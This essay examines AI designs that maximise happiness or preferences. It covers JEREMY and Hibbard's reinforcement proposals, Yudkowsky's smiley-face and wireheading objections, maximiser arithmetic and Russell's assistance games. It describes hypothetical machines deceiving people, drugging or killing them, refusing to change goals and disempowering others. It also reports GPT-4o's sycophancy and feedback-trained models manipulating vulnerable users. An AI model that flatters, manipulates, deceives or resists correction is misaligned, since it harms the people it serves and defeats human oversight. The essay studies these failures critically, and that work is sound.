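A programmer can write a program that adds up pleasure without first settling what pleasure is. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. The user enters each possible action and the names of the people it would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. JEREMY converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and displays the action with the highest total.

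Suppose Ann can spend her savings on a firework display or on mending her leaking roof. The fireworks would be very pleasurable and the dry house somewhat pleasurable, and both are very likely to work out. JEREMY scores the fireworks at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the roof at 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it recommends the fireworks. These scores leave out how long the pleasure will last. The Andersons later published a formula that multiplies intensity, duration and probability, as Bentham would have wanted. If the fireworks give pleasure for one day and the roof for 100, the scores become 1.6 and 80. Both formulas assume that "very pleasurable" is worth exactly twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable", and that each phrase stands for the same amount of pleasure for everybody.

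Utilitarianism is popular with people who build such programs. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and found that researchers discussed it much more than principles such as "do no harm". Part of its appeal is probably that its arithmetic is easy to turn into code.

JEREMY is harmless, since a person thinks of the options, estimates the pleasure and decides whether to take the advice. It can't recommend putting electrodes in people's brains unless someone enters that option. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an ideal version could have an advantage over human beings because it would calculate strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all possible actions. But a program that considered all possible actions would also consider the electrodes. Anderson and colleagues gave up on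 hedonistic utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five others, not because of this problem.

### Machines rewarded by happy people

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in a computer graphics magazine that humans would one day create machines more intelligent than themselves (*Super-intelligent Machines*, 2001). He thought it would be hopeless to control them with laws. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he compares this to defining their behaviour by a fixed set of rules, and proposes shaping what they learn instead. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it.

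The machine would need some way to tell who was happy. *What is This Thing Called Love?*, which outlines the design, starts with simpler machines that learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognition into the intelligent machine as its basic values. The outline rules out using a single figure for average happiness, because that would reward the machine for killing unhappy people. If three people have happiness levels of 6, 5 and −8, the average is 1, but it rises to 5.5 if the third person dies.

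Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, improves the goal by proposing that the machine should aim at long-term satisfaction with life rather than immediate pleasure, and should give later satisfaction nearly as much weight as present satisfaction. This weighting can reverse the machine's choices. Suppose a drug gives Ben 10 units of happiness today and takes away 1 unit on each of the next 30 days. If the machine halves the weight of happiness for each day of delay, the later losses count for about 1 unit in total, and it calculates a net gain of about 9. If it reduces the weight by only 1% a day, the losses count for about 26 units, and it calculates a net loss of about 16.

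Hibbard also wants the machine to give priority to the least happy people, and to go on counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness. If that level is −10, killing the third person in the earlier example lowers the average from 1 to about 0.3. But with both rules in place, once anybody has died, the least happy person is someone at −10 whom the machine can't help, so it would have no reason to help anyone else. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people whose misery nothing can relieve, and said only that designers should avoid it. They could do so by telling the machine to ignore people it can't help, but then it might again gain by killing someone. Counting the dead this way also makes every birth count as a future loss, unless the machine can stop people dying.

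Each of these rules addresses a harmful strategy that Hibbard had thought of. The rules make the design safer, but it still depends on someone thinking of the harmful strategies before the machine finds them.

### From smiles to "true happiness"

Yudkowsky thinks designs like Hibbard's appeal to us because they rely on a kind of reasoning that usually works. We know that turning up a burner makes water boil sooner, even if we can't calculate how soon. Similarly, people smile more when they are happy, so we expect a machine that learns to produce smiles to make people happier. In *Happiness maximizer*, he notes that the proposed goal tends to change as the argument goes on, from smiling faces to pleasure, then to happiness, and finally to "true happiness".

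A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it. A much more powerful one could fix people's faces in a permanent grin or manufacture tiny smiling objects by the trillion. If its reward depends on what its cameras record, it could put pictures of smiles in front of them. Designers who tested the weak machine would see nothing wrong, because it couldn't do any of these things yet.

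The designers might therefore tell the machine to increase pleasure in the world, whatever its cameras show. They would then have to define pleasure. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes where different definitions could lead. Some neuroscientists think of pleasure as a "gloss" that small areas of the brain add to a sensation. If the designers define pleasure as this gloss in human brains, the machine could alter us so that every sensation gets as much of it as possible, or so that we get it from lying still on the ground, which is easy to arrange. If they count any reward signal, including those in computers, the machine could build trillions of tiny programs and set each one's signal to the highest number it can hold.

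The designers could instead show the machine many examples of happy and unhappy people and let it learn the difference. But examples from everyday life don't determine how it should classify something that has never existed, such as a program consisting of little more than a reward centre. The designers can't add every such case, because they won't think of them all.

Yudkowsky then supposes that the machine has somehow learned exactly what people mean by happiness. He imagines a parent who is proud of a daughter who has left on a spaceship for a distant group of galaxies, and who will almost certainly never hear from her again. If an accident destroys the ship, a machine that aims only at happiness will not tell the parent. It might also kill everyone and replace us with creatures that are content to be blissful in little jars, because nothing in its goal counts against death.

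If we say that the parent isn't truly happy, then "true happiness" would depend on events many light years away, because the parent feels the same whether or not the ship is safe. If we kept adding conditions until we had excluded everything we object to, "true happiness" would just mean whatever is good, and telling the machine to maximise it would be no more helpful than telling it to do the right thing.

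In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's indignant reply to the smiley-face objection. Hibbard says that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard adds that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning, a general way of separating a machine's motives from its methods, with one simple kind of neural network. His 2005 paper calls it absurd to suppose that a superintelligence couldn't tell people from smiling dolls when we can. He also wants the machine to keep relearning how to recognise people and their feelings, since technology may change what people are like.

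Hibbard is right that a superintelligence could tell a doll from a person, but it would also have to treat the difference as important. A reward for smiles might count photographs of smiling faces as well as real ones, even if the machine could tell them apart. If the reward depends on smiles, a machine that understands that smiles aren't happiness will still pursue them. Hibbard's best answer is that he wanted the machine to learn to recognise happiness from many kinds of evidence, of which smiles were only one. This makes the crudest version of the criticism unfair to him, but it doesn't help with the parent of the lost daughter, whose face, voice and posture would all be those of a happy person.

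In 2006, someone objected on a mailing list that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that there is a kind of happiness that isn't drug-induced ecstasy. He was right, and satisfaction with life is probably harder to produce with an electrode than pleasure is. But if satisfaction is a state of the brain, a powerful enough machine could produce it directly too, perhaps along with any false beliefs it required.

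These examples involve two different failures. A molecular smiley face feels nothing, so a machine that makes them produces no happiness, and even a hedonist would count that as a failure. The machine that lies to the parent does make the parent happier, but it does so by deceiving them. A hedonist needn't object to the lie unless it leads to greater unhappiness later. Measuring happiness more accurately would help prevent the first failure, but it would also make the machine better at finding pleasant lies.

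### Why a maximiser spends everything on one thing

Both failures become extreme because of how maximisation works. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between ordinary goods, such as food, company and medicine, and direct stimulation of people's brains. Each unit spent on ordinary goods produces 1 unit of measured happiness, and each unit spent on stimulation produces 50. If the machine spends x on ordinary goods and s on stimulation, the total is

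H = x + 50s, where x + s = 100

Putting all resources into stimulation produces 5,000 units of happiness. If the machine moves one unit of resources to ordinary goods, it gains 1 unit of happiness and loses 50, so the total falls to 4,951. The best plan therefore leaves nothing for ordinary goods. The result would be the same if stimulation produced only 1.01 units of happiness per unit of resources, because any advantage over ordinary goods is enough.

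The example doesn't depend on what the 50 units are. They might be real bliss, in which case the machine has maximised happiness and left out everything else. If the machine measures happiness by how hard people work for the next pulse, as in the experiments on rats, the units might be mostly craving.

Ordinary goods get a larger share if stimulation has diminishing returns. Suppose s units of stimulation produce 50 ln(1 + s) units of happiness, where ln is the natural logarithm. The happiness from each additional unit of stimulation still starts at a rate of 50, but the rate falls to 1 when s reaches 49. Beyond that point, ordinary goods produce at least as much happiness per unit, so the machine allocates 49 units to stimulation and 51 to ordinary goods. With 1,000 units, it would still allocate only 49 to stimulation and the other 951 to ordinary goods.

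But diminishing returns within each brain limit the machine only while the number of brains is fixed. Suppose it can grow a new brain for 10 units and spend another 10 on stimulating it. The new brain produces 50 ln(11), or about 120 units of happiness. That is about 6 for each of the 20 units spent, compared with 1 from ordinary goods, so the machine again stops buying ordinary goods and grows brains instead.

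The designers could add a second term to the goal to represent whatever else they value about ordinary life. If this term adds w points for every unit spent on ordinary goods, each of those units is worth 1 + w points, compared with 50 for a unit spent on stimulation. The machine then spends everything on stimulation if w is below 49, and everything on ordinary goods if w is above 49. The designers would have to choose w well, and would not get a mixture in either case.

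A second term with diminishing returns does produce a mixture. If the term is worth 490 ln(x), the machine spends 10 units on ordinary goods and 90 on stimulation, but it would still spend only 10 on ordinary goods if it had a million units. If the designers multiply happiness by x instead of adding a second term, the machine divides its 100 units almost equally, with about 51 for ordinary goods. It keeps roughly the same proportions however many units it has, because a large amount of one factor is worth little without the other.

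So a maximiser need not always go to extremes, and the form of the goal can matter as much as what it includes. But all these versions protect ordinary goods only because the designers included them in the formula. If x counts food and medicine but not privacy, the machine will give up any amount of privacy for a little more of what x counts.

### Would a dangerous machine see the mistake?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the usual story about a happiness machine is incoherent. In this story, people program a superintelligence to make everyone happy, and it forces them all onto a dopamine drip while they scream in protest. If a human suggested this plan, most of us would think they had gone mad. Loosemore accepts that there are hard questions about people who choose to stimulate their own brains, but he objects to calling a machine intelligent when it does something to people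 against their will and claims they asked for it.

A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that programmers make mistakes, and that universal screaming is strong evidence of a mistake. It would have to assume that its conclusions were always correct to carry on. Loosemore thinks a machine that reasoned so badly wouldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous. He would rather build machines whose concepts depend on a huge number of weak constraints, so that no single error could determine what they do, just as no single atom determines the pressure of a gas.

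One reply comes from experience with ordinary optimisation programs. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to work out the best diet for losing weight, and the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had correctly solved the problem he wrote down, which wasn't quite the one he wanted solved. His wife Anne could see that the recipe was absurd before anyone followed it, but if a machine acted on its own plans, nobody would have the chance to catch such a mistake first.

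Loosemore can say that Dantzig's program was stupid and that an intelligent machine would have known nobody drinks 500 gallons of vinegar, but the machine would also have needed a reason to act on that knowledge. A machine can be unsure whether the drip will raise people's dopamine, and check very carefully, without doubting that it should raise dopamine. It can learn what people want from their screaming, but if its goal doesn't mention what they want, this gives it no reason to stop.

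In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to reason about ethics as well as we can, so it would notice that its goal was terrible and change it. Häggström agrees that it could reason about ethics and might sometimes reflect on its goals. But he argues that it would use its present goal as the standard for deciding whether another goal is better.

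In the allocation example, the machine would compare keeping its present goal with adopting the one its designers had in mind. Keeping its goal would produce 5,000 units of measured happiness, while switching and spending everything on ordinary goods would produce 100. By its present standard, switching would be a serious mistake, even though the machine has correctly identified what its designers meant.

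Häggström allows that a machine might sometimes change its goal. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and a stronger one whose goal is to protect ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the other adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the other refuses. The paperclip machine accepts because this will result in more paperclips. Its original goal is the reason for the change, so the example doesn't suggest that machines would change their goals because the goals were wrong.

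This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would prevent forced bliss, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a machine with such a rigid goal. If engineers manage to give a machine the goal of doing what they meant, Loosemore is right that it would be absurd for it to ignore their screams. Telling a programmer's mistakes from their intentions might still be difficult in less obvious cases. For example, a cure for deafness might make most deaf people happier but leave a few as the last members of their community. If the designers had never thought about such a case, the machine couldn't find out what they meant by "make people happy" in it.

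### If hedonism were true

Häggström points out that Müller and Cannon's hope could still come true if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it makes the agent act on it. He calls this combination a "tall order" and doubts that it holds, but he doesn't think we can rule it out. If it does hold, a machine making smiley faces would eventually realise that they were worthless and stop.

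But this would save us only if the true morality favours our survival. If it is total hedonistic utilitarianism, the machine would try to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium. Since human brains produce far less pleasure per kilogram, it would kill us and use the matter we are made of. This would happen even if the machine had been programmed without mistakes, and better moral reasoning would make it more certain.

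If hedonism is true but machines don't automatically act on it, we would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best overall. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we let machines convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keep a small part, perhaps the Milky Way, for ourselves. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so keeping ours would reduce the possible pleasure by only roughly one part in a hundred billion. People and animals could live in our galaxy for billions of years.

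The preserve, like the 99.99% compromise that Bostrom later proposed with Shulman, should appeal to people who are unsure about hedonism. But a strict maximiser would have no reason to agree to it, so the designers would have to make the preserve part of the machine's goal from the start.

### Approval and ratings in real systems

Nobody has built a machine that maximises happiness. The nearest evidence comes from language models trained to win people's approval, and from models that predict how people would rate a situation. These systems optimise approval or ratings rather than happiness.

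In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off.

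This looks like a case of a machine optimising a stand-in instead of what its designers wanted, and it shows how much the balance between two terms in a goal can matter. But it is only weak evidence about machines that aim at happiness, because a thumbs-up records how someone reacted to one answer. A person may approve of an answer that feeds their anger and then be miserable all evening. If a machine maximised pleasure, that misery would count against giving the answer.

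*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in language models trained to get good feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models could learn to pick them out and treat the others normally, which an average rating would hardly reveal. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it happens to real people.

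Other researchers have tried to predict wellbeing directly. *Happiness*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, describes one model that learned to rank video clips by how pleasant they were and another that learned from people's judgements to score written scenarios. The text model was given a trolley problem in which a train is heading for three people and pulling a lever would make it hit one person instead. It scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and doing nothing at −7.9.

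Most people would probably agree with that order, but the numbers don't fit a measure of total happiness. If the loss of one life scores −4.6, the loss of three similar lives should score −13.8. The same textbook gives −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger. If this is on the same scale, a possible electric shock is worse than a train hitting somebody. The model may be estimating how unpleasant a scenario would be for the person in it or reading about it, which is closer to what it could learn from its training examples.

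*Happiness* suggests using such scores to prevent obvious harm. In the real case behind the coin example, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, suggested the challenge to a ten-year-old girl, apparently after finding it online. Alexa could have blocked the suggestion if a model had predicted a very low score for it. This doesn't require precise measurement, since the model only has to predict that electrocution is bad for children.

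The textbook also describes an "artificial conscience" for machines with other goals. The machine scores each action by the reward it expects, and a separate model subtracts a penalty if the action would push wellbeing below some threshold. If a harmful action has an expected reward of 10 and a harmless one has 8, a penalty of 5 lowers the harmful action's score to 5, so the machine chooses the harmless one.

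The machine has no reason to look for electrodes or smiley faces that the model overrates, because it isn't trying to maximise wellbeing. But if the harmful action has an expected reward of 20, it scores 15 after the penalty and the machine still chooses it. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the machine would then gain a lot by finding harmful actions that the model mistakenly scores just above the threshold.

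## Other goals for AI systems, and whether they avoid the same problems

The most obvious alternative to making people happy is to give them what they want. A machine with this goal would let Phoebe, the physicist who refused the experience machine, continue her real life. It would also have a reason to tell the parent of the lost daughter about the accident, if the parent wanted the truth.

### Giving people what they want

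In a 2013 addition to *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Brian Tomasik wrote that he used to favour maximising happiness but had become more inclined to count preferences. If someone wanted to help him, he would ask them to work on what he cares about most, which is reducing suffering. Making him as happy as possible would mean wiping that concern from his brain and filling him with drugs. He thinks we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Preferences can also concern things their owner never experiences. If you secretly read a friend's diary, you go against her wishes even if she never finds out.

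Maximising the satisfaction of preferences doesn't require assuming that everything good for people shares one property, pleasantness, but it still requires measuring satisfaction, comparing it between people and adding it up. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. He suggests that if Dorothy's conviction is twice as strong, it should count twice as much. To apply this, we would need to know what makes it twice as strong. We can't learn that from their choices, because rescaling either person's utilities leaves the choices the same. *My main problem with utilitarianism* points out that multiplying one person's utilities by a large enough factor lets that person decide everything.

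We could score everyone's best outcome 100 and their worst 0. Tomasik objects by imagining an agent whose only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63. The extra cookie would take it from 0 to 100, the same gain someone else might get from having a fulfilling life instead of being tortured to death. Tomasik would weight preferences by intensity instead, which seems right in this case. But if intensity means how strongly someone feels, we still have to compare feelings between minds.

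A person's preferences are also hard to count. Ann would rather not be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, though she has never thought about it. She has countless preferences like this, and nearly all of them are satisfied all the time. Pleasures are easier to count in this respect, because they exist only while someone feels them.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also wants machines to satisfy preferences, but thinks it is a mistake to give them a fixed list of those preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. He models this as an "assistance game", in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's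 preferences, but only the person knows them.

Suppose a robot is thinking of cutting down a tree in Ann's garden. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would be worth 10 units to her and a 20% chance that it would cost her 20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot announces its plan and lets Ann stop it, it cuts down the tree only if she wants it to, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to let Ann switch it off. If it were certain that she wanted the tree gone, it would gain nothing by waiting.

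This makes the robot much safer than one with a fixed goal, as long as Ann's behaviour is good evidence of what she wants. Russell admits that it often isn't. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose.

The robot also needs to be able to learn more. Russell notes that if no further evidence is possible, a robot can average over its uncertainty and treat the result as a definite goal. Suppose it must choose between ordinary goods, worth 1 per unit of resources, and direct stimulation of people's brains. It assigns a 10% probability to a theory on which stimulation is worth 50 per unit, and 90% to one on which it is worth nothing. The average is 5, so if nothing could change these probabilities, the robot would spend everything on stimulation, even though stimulation is probably worthless by its own estimate. On Russell's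 proposal, people's protests would count as evidence that they don't want stimulation. People can answer questions about what they want much more easily than questions about which theory of value is true.

The robot doesn't need to compare or add up different people's preferences when only one person is involved, but it does if Ben next door loves the tree. Russell lists comparing and adding up preferences among the problems his proposal leaves open.

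### Changing what people want

An AI system can also satisfy people's preferences with few resources by changing them. Suppose it takes 10 units of resources to give Ann the large garden she wants, but only 1 unit to persuade her to be content with a window box. A machine that aimed only to maximise the number of satisfied preferences would persuade her and use the other 9 units to persuade nine more people. This closely parallels the assumption that happiness can be produced apart from its usual causes.

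Russell (2022) raises this problem himself in *If We Succeed* and compares it to the way propaganda makes people accept those in power. He thinks something similar already happens on social media, where programs that maximise clicks can learn to make people's clicking more predictable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a 2022 formal analysis of the same incentive, in which a recommendation system does better by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

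Tomasik gives an even easier method. If satisfied preferences are good in themselves, we could do good by giving everyone the extra preference that 2 + 2 should equal 4. He contrasts this with a view that we should bring about what people actually want, and that creating new wants does no good even if we satisfy them. The philosopher Christoph Fehige calls such a view "anti-frustrationism". On this view, adding the preference about arithmetic does no good, and a machine that followed Ann's existing wishes wouldn't swap her garden for a window box. But the view also implies that we do no good by creating people whose lives fully satisfy them, which many people would find too pessimistic.

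We would also have to decide which of Ann's preferences count, because they will change as she gets older even if no machine interferes. A machine that follows only her present preferences has a reason to stop her developing new ones, while one that follows her future preferences has a reason to shape them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to choose any standard of success when some changes in what people want may be legitimate.

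One option is to limit how much a machine may influence people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under some baseline, then limiting both the total difference over a period and the change at any single step. These limits would rule out turning Ann into a different person overnight, but they don't distinguish a good teacher from a manipulator. The result also depends on the baseline, because even without the machine, her friends and advertising would still have shaped Ann's tastes.

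### A list of goods

Designers could instead tell the machine to promote several things at once. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, discuss PERMA, a psychological measure of wellbeing that covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. They argue that someone with electrodes in their pleasure centres, or with their face paralysed into a smile, is unlikely to do well on all five.

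Whether this protects anyone depends on how the machine combines the five scores. Suppose Ann's ordinary life scores 6 on each, for a total of 30. If electrodes would give her 40 for positive emotions and 0 for everything else, a machine that adds the scores will choose the electrodes. A longer list doesn't help if enough of one good can always make up for losing the others.

If no score can go above 10, the electrodes are worth only 10 and Ann's ordinary life ranks higher. Judging a life by its lowest score would also favour the ordinary life, by 6 to 0. But if achievement were Ann's lowest score, the machine would refuse to relieve her severe pain whenever this made her achieve slightly less. A cap avoids that result, but it limits only the value of each life, so the machine could still create billions of beings designed to reach 10 on every item with as few resources as possible.

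The list also has to refer to real relationships and achievements. If the AI measures relationships by asking people how loved they feel, Phoebe would get an excellent score in the experience machine.

The same difficulty arises when the goods on the list are measures of a whole population's happiness. Suppose we value both total and average happiness, and choose a weight that makes them equally important for 8 billion people. Each unit of average happiness then counts as much as 8 billion units of total happiness. If everyone is at level 500, the total and the average each contribute 4,000 billion, for a combined score of 8,000 billion. But 8 trillion people at level 1 would score slightly higher, with 8,000 billion from the total and 8 billion from the average. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) makes the general point that a fixed exchange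 rate that seems sensible for today's population can make the average almost irrelevant in a much larger one.

### Judging how we get there

Aliman and Kester accept that even a good measure of wellbeing isn't enough. A machine told to make all people flourish could kill everyone, since there would then be nobody who wasn't flourishing. It could also carry out a secret genocide and leave only a few flourishing people who know nothing about it.

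Aliman and Kester think these plans score well because the machine evaluates only the outcome. Their proposal, "augmented utilitarianism", assigns utility to the whole change, including the starting point and the action as well as the result. The utility also depends on how evaluators react when they imagine that change. The genocide would horrify people today, so it would get a very low score even if its survivors were happy. Because people are bad at predicting their reactions, Aliman and Kester suggest letting them experience possible futures in virtual reality. Society would keep revising the goal as it learned more.

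This gives up the idea that only the happiness in the outcome matters, and it deals well with the two genocides. It still produces a number for the machine to maximise, and a society has to combine its members' reactions somehow. The reactions may also be bad. If Edgeworth's contemporaries had set the goal, it would probably have included their prejudices about race and class. A machine scored on its evaluators' approval would also have a reason to change the evaluators, perhaps by using the virtual reality to persuade them.

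### Rankings that go round in a circle

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argues that machines making important decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an exact utility function at all. He bases this on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them concerns populations like these:

1. A million people, all at level 100.
2. A million people at level 101, plus a vast crowd at level 1.
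3. As many people as in population 2, all at level 2.
4. As many people as in population 3, all at level 3.

Population 2 seems no worse than population 1, because it makes the original million happier and adds lives worth living. If population 2 adds enough people, population 3 seems at least as good as population 2, because everyone in it is equally happy and nearly everyone is better off. Population 4 is better than population 3, because everybody is happier. So population 4 should be better than population 1. But most people think that some population of wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If population 1 is such a population, the ranking is circular.

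A utility function gives each population one number, so its rankings can't be circular, and it has to violate at least one of these four judgements. Teaching the machine by example doesn't avoid this, because people who make all four judgements will give it inconsistent examples. Aliman and Kester reply that such theorems don't apply if the ranking depends on the evaluators' state of mind. That allows people in different situations to rank populations differently, but the four judgements are still inconsistent if someone makes them all in the same situation.

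Eckersley proposes two alternatives. In the first, the machine can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in a circle undecided, because if it left only one undecided, the others would imply the answer. In our example, accepting the first three judgements already implies that population 4 is better than population 1.

In the second, the machine gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or higher. For a circle with n steps, at least one must be 1/n or higher. The machine could then choose the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask a person. If the required margin were 50 percentage points, the machine would ask a person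 when one option had a 70% chance of being best and the other 30%.

This rule doesn't average the theories into one goal, so it avoids the problem with the 10% chance that stimulation is valuable. But it ignores how much is at stake. If one option has a 90% chance of being very slightly better and the other has a 10% chance of being enormously better, the rule chooses the first.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines that are certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while uncertain machines will try to disempower only agents that threaten many different goals. He doesn't prove this, but he supports it with a comparison to totalitarian politics, which often rests on moral certainty. A machine unsure which of ten goals was right could still find that more energy and less interference would help with all ten. Uncertainty also can't prevent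 a mistake shared by every ranking the machine considers.

### Settling for less than the maximum

Designers could also keep an imperfect measure of happiness and make the machine pursue it less hard. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If it has to raise the measured happiness of nursing home residents to 7 out of 10, it can stop once a garden and better food have done so. But its goal would also allow permanent sedation that produced a score of 10.

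A limited goal can also lead to unlimited effort. Eckersley mentions Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips and keeps recounting them in case it has made a mistake. A happiness machine might keep testing the residents for the same reason. Eckersley thinks designers could probably avoid this by rounding the machine's estimate of its chance of success, or by subtracting a small penalty for each extra action.

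A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, starts with fairly safe actions, such as things people might ordinarily do, and picks one at random from the fraction that scores highest on its measure.

Suppose the source contains 1,000 equally likely plans for the nursing home. Most involve music, visitors or trips, but one is to sedate everybody, and the machine's measure wrongly ranks this first. A maximiser will always choose sedation. A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so its chance of choosing sedation is 1%. If it keeps only the top 1%, the chance rises to 10%. In general, a quantiliser that keeps a fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely as the source to choose any given plan.

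This guarantee doesn't require anyone to predict which plan the machine will overrate. But it depends on how safe the source is, and small risks build up. If the machine makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Satisficers and quantilisers also rely on whatever assumptions went into the measure. If Ann's happiness and Ben's have no common scale, choosing randomly from the plans with the top 10% of combined scores doesn't create one.

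### Many checks instead of one goal

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligent systems don't work by maximising one quantity. Animals have many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, pain makes it pull back, and fear makes it run when a twig cracks. These mechanisms often conflict, which Heylighen thinks is useful because each can stop another from going to extremes. He borrows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. On this model, a person needs enough food, rest and company, and a huge amount of one doesn't make up for having none of another.

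Heylighen thinks a strict maximiser would be worse at its job as well as more dangerous. It would look for loopholes in its measure and ignore ideas that didn't obviously raise its score. It would also face too many possibilities. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways, more than any computer could check. Language models avoid this by choosing plausible next words. Since they learn what is plausible from human writing, Heylighen argues, they pick up human values along with human knowledge. He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using people as raw material.

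The strongest reply is that a machine can pursue one goal very effectively without checking every possibility. Russell notes that the board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, yet in 2017 the program AlphaGo beat the world champion. It had a single fixed goal and learned which moves were worth considering. Heylighen could answer that what a program learns in Go may not carry over to the real world, which lacks Go's simple rules. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine could find the perfect plan for maximising happiness, but an imperfect plan could still do a lot of harm. A machine could also find the loopholes that Heylighen himself warns about without a perfect search.

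Heylighen's confidence in the values that models learn from text also seems too strong. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones, although their training text included plenty of writing that condemns manipulation. He acknowledges that chatbots can flatter people and make their delusions worse. So further training to maximise a single score can evidently override some of what a model has learned from human writing.

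### Rules for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes giving AI systems standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in those systems. It argues that using a single utility scale overlooks the possibility that some values have no common measure. Suppose Ann can't decide whether to become a doctor or a violinist. If the two careers were exactly equal for her, an extra £10 a year for being a doctor would decide the matter. It obviously wouldn't, so perhaps neither career is better for her and they aren't equal either.

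A good doctor tells patients the truth, asks for their consent and treats their illnesses. She doesn't try to maximise their happiness. An AI assistant could follow similar norms without a scale of happiness, and it usually wouldn't need to add anything up across people.

AI companies already do some of this. Heylighen describes how they train models on human feedback, ask experts to try to provoke bad behaviour, and sometimes give the model a written "constitution" of ethical rules, citing Anthropic's from 2026. OpenAI also put other standards above immediate approval when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

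Norms help much less when a decision is about how to divide something between people. Britain's National Health Service, for example, assigns a value to each year of life a treatment is expected to save, adjusted for the quality of that life. Eckersley points out that a program that allocated doctors' time would have to make similar trade-offs, whether or not its designers wrote them down. Even if it were honest with every patient and asked for their consent, it would still have to decide whether to give an hour of a surgeon's time to Ann or to Ben.
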